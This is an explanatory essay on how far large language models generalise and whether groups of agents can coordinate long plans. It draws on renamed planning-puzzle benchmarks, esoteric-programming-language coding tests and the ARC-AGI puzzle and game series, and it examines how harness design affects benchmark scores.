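# How far large language models generalise, and whether they can coordinate long multi-agent plans

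## What generalisation and coordination mean, and how one might limit the other

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Developers now also set many copies of a model to work on a single job, sometimes thousands of copies over several days, and people disagree about whether such groups can carry out a long plan. Much of this disagreement goes back to an older one about how well a single model handles problems unlike the ones it learned from.

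### What a model learns from

Developers train an LLM in stages. During pre-training, an algorithm has the model guess each next piece of text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes the training text as essentially everything on the internet. Later stages use narrower material, such as sample conversations and exercises in mathematics or programming that a computer can mark. In reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers makes the steps that led to them more likely next time. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model that works on a project for a week can keep what it learns only in text that it can reread.

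Generalisation means success on cases that were not in the training data. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* illustrates it with the question of whether a network that has learned from a thousand labelled photographs of bananas can recognise a cartoon banana. A task is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs systematically from the training data, in form, combination or length. Nearly every message that people type into a chatbot is new as a string of words, but writing another letter of complaint to an airline is hardly OOD for a model trained on thousands of them.

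Addition illustrates each kind of difference. For example, a model's training data might contain many sums in ordinary digits, but none with numbers longer than five digits.

A new surface form would be the same sums with the letters A to J in place of the digits 0 to 9, so that 47 + 38 = 85 becomes EH + DI = IF. The steps of the addition stay the same. Someone who knows the code would be slow at first but would reach the right answer.

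A new combination joins familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. For example, the training data might contain totals of receipts, and lists of numbers in order of size, but never a request to put five receipts in order of their totals. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) extends this to longer tasks, asking whether a model can compose "atomic" skills that are abundant in the training data into whole sequences of actions that are rare there. Researchers call the shortfall the compositionality gap, which is the difference between a model's success rate on the sub-tasks alone and its success rate on the task that they compose. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, trace the concept to work by Press and colleagues in 2023.

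Length generalisation is success on problems that need more steps than any in the training data. For example, a model trained on sums of five-digit numbers might be asked to add two fifty-digit numbers. The rule for carrying is the same, but the model must apply it ten times as often, and a small chance of error at each step adds up.

Tasks outside a laboratory mix the three kinds, and it is often hard to tell how much of each a task contains, because companies seldom publish their training data. A problem that looks new may have been on a web page the developer collected. Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data, makes recall look like generalisation.

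### Agents and groups of agents

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and reading their results. Albayaydh and colleagues trace the usual form of the loop to ReAct, a 2023 method in which the model repeatedly writes out its reasoning, takes an action and receives an observation. For example, an agent that repairs a program reads the error message, edits a file, runs the program and reads the next error message.

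How long the model can keep this up depends on its context window and its harness. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, and the harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work on long tasks, warns against confusing the number of steps a task requires with the size of the context window, or either of them with memory that lasts from one session to the next. When a task outgrows the window, the harness can have the model summarise its work so far, drop the old text and let the model continue from the summary. Any detail the summary omits is lost unless the agent has saved it in a file.

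Many agents can also use a verifier, meaning a test, proof checker or judge, to check whether a piece of work is correct.

In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task, each with its own context, and exchange messages or files. Besides doing the work itself, they have to coordinate. *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site Infobae, defines coordination as dividing up tasks, passing them on without losing context, and catching other people's errors. The article discusses *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), an essay by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind, which treats coordination as a capability separate from competence at individual skills such as coding or mathematics. In the essay's theoretical model, an AI system can be far ahead on one and behind on the other. Imas adds that most benchmarks do not yet track coordination.

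The plan for a group can come from people, as when a programmer decides in advance that one agent will write, another will test and a third will review. It can also come from an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work and assigns parts to other agents. *SyncPlan* (2026) uses an LLM as an orchestrator for video games. The LLM observes the state of the game and writes chains of actions for several simpler agents, such as two cooks who must prepare and deliver a dish together. Or the agents may start with little more than a goal and a way to send messages, and work out how to divide the work by writing to each other.

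The boundaries are loose in practice. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes Economy of Minds, a system in which agents bid in a market for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Researchers at Harvard designed the market's rules, and the agents gradually developed specialised roles under them. To credit a model with planning, one has to know which part of the plan was the model's own.

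### From novelty to coordination

The argument that limits on generalisation also limit coordination has two premises. The first is that large efforts lasting days or weeks keep producing new situations, such as when two agents have changed the same file in incompatible ways, or a requirement that everybody relied on proves contradictory. The second is that language models fail in new situations. If both are true, language models cannot coordinate such efforts, however good they are at the separate pieces of work.

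Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, defends the second premise in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He holds that LLMs have persistent weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation, and that success on a small version of a problem can "seduce you" into believing that the model has a general solution when it has none. He would leave pattern recognition to neural networks and use classical AI techniques to help with planning. Marcus is writing about single models, but applying his view to groups takes only a short further inference, since an orchestrator is itself a language model that plans.

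Others have made the case in weaker or stronger forms. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Egg Syntax (2024) argued that a general reasoner would not struggle with the fairly easy planning problems that LLMs fail, and suggested that LLMs' apparent successes may be simple extensions of examples in the training data. Egg Syntax left open whether the limitation is real, whether larger models would remove it, and whether tools could get round it. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues made a stronger claim, quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, that an LLM facing a game it has not seen will meet "almost certain failure". A steady record of success on unseen games would refute that claim.

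Another argument concerns duration. People who spend a month on a project learn from it, and by the end they can handle problems that would have defeated them at the start. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that modern LLMs cannot do this "continual learning", and that many researchers regard the lack as a major roadblock. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, does not think that letting a model reread its notes in a bigger context window would be enough. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he compares a model reading its context to a statistician choosing among hypotheses, who cannot reach the right one through more evidence if it is far outside the set being considered. On this view, notes help only while the project needs ideas that the weights can already supply. This is the most serious version of the argument for efforts lasting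 weeks, and it applies to many copies of a model as well as to one.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, rejects the conclusion, though he once held a similar view. He had expected that people would need to design groups of agents as carefully as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, from the autumn of 2026, he changed his mind, writing that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do". He argues that much of management exists because workers have their own goals, hoard information and need time and effort to communicate, and that agents have far fewer of these problems. Part of his evidence comes from using OpenAI's coding agent. When he asked it for article ideas, it started three agents unprompted, and when he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen. These examples show a model dividing up small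 jobs, but the argument is about the long, unglamorous work that fills most of an organisation's time, and Mollick says he does not know how well self-organising agents handle that. In a later essay, *The Organizational AI Gap*, he calls AI "still a single-player technology" inside companies, where nobody is sure what an AI colleague's role should be.

### Where the argument could fail

When two agents' edits clash, the details are new, since this file and these edits have never existed before. But the kind of event is familiar, and programmers have written a great deal online about how to handle it. The first premise is obviously true if "new" means new in its details, while the second is plausible only if it means systematically different. The two premises therefore support the conclusion together only if long projects regularly produce systematic novelty at the points where agents have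 to coordinate.

Even where generalisation and coordination are connected, developers may train coordination directly. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, according to interviews with its researcher Noam Brown summarised in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. A model trained this way could meet an unfamiliar chemistry problem and still have practice in splitting up problems and asking other agents for results. A defender of the argument can answer that the model's coordination skills would then have to generalise too. If the training groups were small, worked for an hour and consisted of copies of one model, then working in a large group of unfamiliar agents for a month is also OOD.

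Tools and checks may also let an agent repair individual errors. The argument assumes that a failure is final, but an agent that writes a faulty function, runs the tests and reads the error message can try again. It will succeed if the verifier catches the error and a later attempt is right, which is possible even for a model that is often wrong. An agent cannot repair errors this way where no verifier exists, as with a judgement about what a customer will want in six months. Albayaydh and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for an agent's inability to tell which of several attempts solved the task. Marcus's remedy is to hand planning to a classical planning program. The system as a whole could then coordinate well even if he is right about language models.

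Finally, no single agent needs to hold the whole plan, much as a car manufacturer builds cars that no employee could build alone. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. Dividing the work helps a lot with length, because each agent gets a piece short enough to handle. As Understanding AI observes, splitting a task is a way round the limited context window. It helps much less with unfamiliar form or unfamiliar combinations. Copies of a model share their weights and so, as Infobae remarks, may share their blind spots, in which case another copy adds capacity but not independent judgement. Someone or something also has to fit the pieces together, and context can be lost at every hand-over.

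A group's failure does not by itself confirm the argument, because agents that are excellent at novel problems could still waste their time on messages. Albayaydh and colleagues point out that the theory of multi-agent systems is decades older than LLMs and had already identified coordination overhead as a central problem for any collection of autonomous parts.

### Five questions for any case

Headlines tend to leave out the facts that determine how much a particular success or failure bears on generalisation, coordination or the link between them. A reader can identify those facts by asking five questions.

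1. How new was the task? It may have been new in form, in combination or in length, and contamination may mean that it was hardly new at all. A group that rebuilds a well-known kind of program has shown less generalisation than one that solves an open problem, even if the program is enormous.

2. How long did it run? Hours on the clock are one measure, but a thousand agents working for an hour have done a great deal of work without any of them following a plan for longer than an hour. For single models the research organisation METR measures a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%.

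3. Who made the plan? If people divided the work and stepped in when it stalled, the result is evidence about the agents' labour and only weakly about their ability to organise it.

4. How was progress checked? A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs lets a group discard thousands of bad ideas at no risk. A judge that is itself a language model may share the blind spots of the agents it marks.

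5. How does one agent do on the same task? The single-agent baseline is the result of one agent given the same task, information and, ideally, the same computing budget as the group. The budget is the part that comparisons most easily get wrong: a hundred agents working for two hours use about as much computing as one agent working for two hundred, and a lone agent that gets only two hours has had a hundredth of the resources.

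## Familiar problems in unfamiliar form: renamed planning puzzles and rare programming languages

One way to test generalisation is to take a problem that models already solve and change only how it looks. A model that has learned the method should do almost as well on the new version. Researchers have tried this by renaming the objects and actions in planning puzzles, and by asking for solutions to programming exercises in rarely used languages.

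### Stacking blocks under other names

In the puzzle Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table into a required set of stacks. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues included the puzzle in PlanBench (2023), a set of planning tests for language models. They also tried Mystery Blocksworld, a version with different names for everything. Here is a three-block task next to one possible renaming.

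| | Blocksworld | The same task, renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A. A and B are on the table. Nothing is on B or C. The hand is empty. | The spoon adores the river. The river and the lamp are awake. The lamp and the spoon are loud. It is raining. |
| Goal | A is on B, and B is on C. | The river adores the lamp, and the lamp adores the spoon. |
| Plan | Lift C off A. Put C on the table. Pick up B. Put B on C. Pick up A. Put A on B. | Forgive spoon, river. Paint spoon. Borrow lamp. Invite lamp, spoon. Borrow river. Invite river, lamp. |

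The solver also gets the rules under the new names. In the original puzzle, the hand can pick up a block if the block is on the table with nothing on it and the hand is empty. In the renamed version, one can borrow anything that is awake and loud if it is raining. Borrowing the lamp stops the rain, and inviting starts it again. A patient person could solve the task without guessing that it was about blocks.

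Renaming the terms in a puzzle does not affect a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. The planner begins with a list of the facts that hold at the start, finds every action whose conditions are on the list, and works out which facts each action would add or remove. It repeats this until it reaches a list that contains the goal. It compares names only to see whether they are identical, so replacing "is on" with "adores" leaves the search exactly the same. A language model, however, has learned from text in which hands pick things up and put them on tables, and renaming removes whatever help that gives.

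PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report that early LLMs were unreliable even on these tasks and failed almost completely on renamed versions. They tested whether newer models do better.

### Newer models on larger tasks

Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight planning domains from a 2023 competition for planning programs. The domains include Blocksworld, elevator control and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks, and some need plans of over a thousand steps. Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs read, along with worked examples from two other domains. It had one attempt and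 no tools. A validation program accepted or rejected its plan. For the renamed versions, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

The table shows how many tasks each system solved. It includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026 that the researchers added in a revision, and Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 competition.

| System | All tasks (of 360) | All tasks, renamed | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, renamed |
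|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Each generation of models scored higher than the last and lost less when the puzzles used random names. With random names, GPT-4.1 solved no tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer than with ordinary names, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. There was only one attempt at each of the 45 tasks, so I would not read much into that difference or into Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planner.

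Corrêa and colleagues also read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out before answering. The model consistently worked out which puzzle lay behind the random strings in four of the eight domains, recognising Sokoban, for instance, from the pattern of its rules, but never did so in the other four. Recognition might let a model fall back on solutions from its training data, yet the score fell by seven tasks in both the recognised domains (from 104 to 97) and the unrecognised ones (from 141 to 134). Recognising the puzzle therefore explains little of the result, although a model can use something it has learned without naming it.

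The models did best where a plan repeats one routine many times. In Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches to children with allergies, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, where several planetary vehicles divide up the work of collecting samples and images, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini 16. In Blocksworld, Gemini usually put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom. This method works for any number of blocks, so a Blocksworld plan with hundreds of steps requires a lot of accuracy but no new ideas after the first few moves.

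### What a renaming gap can and cannot show

If a model's score drops after renaming, the original names were helping it. Familiar words may have prompted it to recall solutions to similar puzzles. It may also have sensibly used ordinary knowledge, such as that "drive" means a truck will end up somewhere else. The random strings are also harder to work with. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that knows the method but reaches its token limit before finishing gets the same score as one that doesn't know the method.

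Further tests could partly separate these explanations. If replacing the random strings with short everyday words closed most of the gap, difficulty handling the strings would be the likelier cause. Raising the limit on reasoning length would test the same thing. Neither test would show how many similar puzzles a model was trained on, which would require experiments on models whose training data is fully known.

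The size of the remaining gap matters more than its cause when judging the argument that LLMs cannot plan. A model that relied wholly on familiar words could not have solved 231 tasks without them. The strong version of the argument fairly described GPT-4.1 on these tasks, but it is wrong about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Pairing a model with a planner or a checker

The early failures led Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of PlanBench's creators, to argue with colleagues in a 2024 position paper that LLMs cannot plan but can help with planning. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, summarises the proposal: a model suggests a plan, a validator checks it, and the validator's feedback helps the model improve its next attempt. A sound validator never passes an invalid plan, so the model's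 mistakes waste time but do no other harm.

Daneshi and colleagues would give the model less to do by having a classical planner write the whole plan and call an LLM agent for each step. For a trip to a conference, the planner might call for a flight, a hotel and a taxi, and the agent would choose the particular flight with the budget in mind. If a booking fails, the agent tries again. If a booking succeeds but clashes with the rest of the schedule, a monitoring program detects the clash and the planner makes a new plan. Daneshi and colleagues advise against giving agents long tasks without such a planner, and write that LLMs still plan less well than classical programs.

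Corrêa and colleagues' results weaken the case for taking planning away from models, because their models had no planner, tools or feedback, and the best of them kept up with the competition winners. The results do much less to weaken the case for checking models' plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, and without a validator a user could not tell a faulty plan from a good one. Classical planners also need far less computation, often finding a plan within seconds on a single processor core, and they keep a decisive advantage when the task calls for the shortest possible plan.

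But a planner or validator only works once somebody has written down every available action with its conditions and effects. This is easy for block-stacking puzzles and feasible for travel bookings. Agents dividing up a week of software development have no such list, and some of the actions they need may not occur to anyone until the work is under way. Kambhampati's remedy is therefore strongest where the rules are known in advance, which is not the case for the projects people have in mind when they doubt that agents can coordinate.

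### The same exercises in rare programming languages

Renaming the objects and actions in a planning puzzle doesn't change the steps that solve it. Solving a problem in a rare programming language demands more, because the solver has to implement a familiar method with unfamiliar commands.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asks models to solve 80 short exercises, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list, in five "esoteric" languages designed to be strange. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs read like plays, Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, and Unlambda has no variables. All five languages can in principle compute anything that Python can, but they are rare. In May 2026,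 GitHub, the main website for sharing code, listed 684,596 projects under the topic Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

Adding two numbers takes one line of Python, but a Brainfuck program has to read the input one character at a time, convert the digits into numbers, keep track of minus signs and convert the answer back into characters.

The five models were GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each received the language's documentation along with the exercise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 exercises in both Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, the best results were nine of 80 in Befunge-98, five in Brainfuck, two in Shakespeare, one in Unlambda and none in Whitespace. All the exercises solved in the rare languages came from the easiest quarter.

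GPT-5.4 solved the nine and the five when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the output of the interpreter, the software that runs the code. Without this feedback it solved two in each language. Adding a second model as a critic did not help further, and three worked examples in the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. The models' Brainfuck programs usually ran but gave wrong answers, while in Whitespace the models kept writing visible characters even when the prompt forbade them.

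On their project page from March 2026, Sharma and Chopra concluded from the results that code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". They are more careful in their revised paper, where they attribute the gap to scarce training data but acknowledge that establishing the cause would require a controlled experiment, for example with an invented language of matched complexity that models had seen to varying degrees.

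One objection is that these languages are hard for everyone, and Sharma and Chopra report no human scores for comparison. They reply that models do well on extremely hard mathematics and in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. The mathematics doesn't answer the objection, which is about hard languages rather than hard problems. Rust doesn't answer it either, because its designers meant people to use it. Sharma and Chopra also note that one of them solved most of the exercises using only the documentation and an interpreter, which shows that the documentation was sufficient. But that author could test programs freely, while the models could revise theirs at most five times.

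### What changed when the models had tools

In June 2026 the same group published a follow-up without this restriction, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). The researchers gave six agents a workspace where they could edit files and run code any number of times. The agents worked through the 80 exercises in order and kept their files from one exercise to the next. They had three official submissions per exercise and saw only how many hidden tests each one passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

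GPT-5.4 now solved 319 of 320 exercises, including all 80 in Whitespace, where it had previously solved none. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87% across the four languages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 66%. Among the remaining agents, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 33%, Claude Haiku 4.5 25% and Kimi K2.5 11%. An interpreter is evidently not enough by itself, since Haiku stayed near the bottom in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 no matter how many test runs the researchers allowed it.

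The strongest agents often avoided writing the difficult languages by hand. When Opus 4.6 had to add two numbers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse pieces that worked, so it no longer had to keep track of the whole layout while writing symbols. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and their instructions to the agents did not suggest it.

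When Sharma and colleagues prohibited the models from using another language to generate Brainfuck code, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved exercises to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the five it managed with limited feedback, so the freedom to test and revise seems to have helped a good deal on its own. JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code. The prohibition made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare.

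The 29 Brainfuck solutions that the agents produced unaided are a reasonable measure of what the model's weights contain. A sceptic could also call them the true measure of generalisation, because the agents got their higher score by using a language they knew. But people also handle unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and the agents found this conversion themselves. The 79 is the relevant number for judging whether a system can finish an unfamiliar job, at least where it can test its own work.

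The follow-up also gives reason to doubt that scarcity is the main explanation. Brainfuck has by far the most public code of the four languages, yet the six agents' average score was lowest in Brainfuck and highest in Whitespace. How awkward a language is to write seems to matter at least as much as how rarely a model has seen it. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the tasks are formally OOD, because they cannot inspect the training data of the strongest models.

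Another experiment in the follow-up tested whether the successful strategy could be passed on to weaker agents, first as written advice and then with a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions to the exercises. In Brainfuck, the advice left Sonnet 4.6 at 12 solved exercises, and the library raised it to 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from five to eight with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Haiku 4.5 never got beyond seven. An orchestrator may therefore gain very little from sending weaker agents a good description of what to do, and much more from sending them working tools. It would have to build those tools itself, however, whereas here the researchers assembled the library from the stronger agents' work.

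## Puzzles designed to be new: ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles invented for them, rather than old planning puzzles with new names, so a solver has to discover each puzzle's rule as well as apply it.

The ARC-AGI tests grew out of a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where the AI researcher François Chollet equated a system's intelligence with how efficiently it acquires skills. This efficiency depends on what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase it by adding training data. Suppose two people play chess equally well, one after fifty games and the other after fifty thousand. If they began with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024),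 a commentary on his work, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles.

Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside the definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, every first grid contains green outlines on a black background, and in every second grid the space inside the outlines is yellow. The new grid contains an outline with a gap. A solver who inferred "fill whatever is enclosed" correctly leaves the space inside that outline black, while a solver who inferred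 "put yellow next to green" adds yellow there and gets the task wrong.

Such a task requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, people need about 30 seconds for a task in ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes for one in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025 in which a task may combine several rules. Chollet co-founded the foundation, a non-profit that runs the tests and is usually called ARC Prize.

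### How the grid puzzles became familiar

ARC-AGI-1 remained largely unsolved for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and language models that answered without first reasoning did poorly. Scores rose sharply in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer.

Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, o3 solved about 3% of it. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a task, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a task. The best entry in that year's competition, which strictly limits computing power, reached 24% at $0.20 a task. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

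ARC Prize questions such scores. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not name the test or mention colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colours that ARC tasks assign to those numbers. It had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material.

Keeping the test tasks secret does not prevent this kind of familiarity. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks and solve them, keep the solutions that a checker confirms, and train on the reasoning. With enough practice tasks, a secret task will closely resemble several of them. *ARC-AGI-3* states that ARC Prize believes this happened with both grid tests, deliberately or accidentally. Gemini's colours prove only that the model knew the format, not how many points the familiarity added to its score.

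### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, described this as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The board changes only after the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

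In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. A small picture in the top left corner shows the target. To win, a player must find out what each key does, guess that the picture is the target, realise that the container's rotation determines where the paint goes, and then rotate and dip in the right order. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 played it in the spring of 2026. By its fourth action the model had identified the key that rotates the container, and by its sixth it had observed the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

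The first level of each game works as a tutorial. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels recombine the mechanics into harder puzzles, so a player who got through the first level by luck soon struggles. The designers banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

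ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level at first sight. This is the basis for its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the playing logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

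The score rewards economy of action. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions that a middling human player needed, divides it by the number that the agent needed, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If people need 20 actions to finish a level and the agent needs 40, the agent scores (20/40)², or 25%, on that level. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels make up 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. An agent that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people need, then gets stuck on the fourth, scores 25% of 6/15, which is 10%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

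At launch, beating the human count earned no bonus, The Decoder reported. A revision in April allows a small bonus by letting the ratio in the formula rise to 1.15, but no game can score more than the weighted share of levels completed.

### Public and hidden games

There are 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet. It keeps the other 55 fully private for its competition, where entries run offline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that competition entries are limited to nine hours on a single graphics processor, which excludes the large commercial models.

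The hidden sets guard against contamination in two ways. Their solutions are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised them, and their games share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public games should not help much. The protection is weaker for the semi-private set, because every test of a commercial model sends the games to a company's servers. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

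### From under 1% to 62.7%

The table lists official scores on the semi-private games, in the order in which the models appeared between March and September 2026.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% | over $10,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% | – |
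| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |

When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it rewrote the instructions to invite models to carry useful notes from one turn to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Better instructions may therefore account for some of the rise in scores, but hardly for the climb from 1.5% to 62.7%, which came after the change.

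ARC Prize studied the early failures by reviewing 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. AI tools read the replays first, and a person checked the findings. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but could not turn the observation into a rule, as in the game cd82. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions as a result. A model could also finish a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept this mistaken theory in the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, and never recovered.

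By September, however, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people, even when they solved a game. It now observes that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands the mechanics.

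The 62.7% score could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from playing most levels well and failing the rest. The second is more likely if understanding is all or nothing.

Astra is still expensive. The Standard run cost an average of about $475 a game over 55 games, and the Provider Adapter run about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses.

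### Two scores for one model

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% appeared on the same day, for the same games. They differ because the two harnesses let the model keep different information between moves.

With the Standard harness, the model sees the board, replies with an action and may add notes for later. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move. OpenAI examined this setup in July and found that GPT-5.6 Sol was in effect working out the game afresh every turn, using only brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 board takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold about forty boards at most, while some games run to hundreds of moves.

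The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. It also uses compaction, OpenAI's name for summarising a conversation that has grown too long. OpenAI uses both features in its own products. In the July experiment, the two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort with each harness:

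| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored higher than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* singles this out as the most telling comparison. If "none" turns off private reasoning completely, preserved reasoning cannot explain the 96.7%, and better handling of the conversation history must account for most of the gain. Runs that change one feature at a time would settle this, but ARC Prize has not published any.

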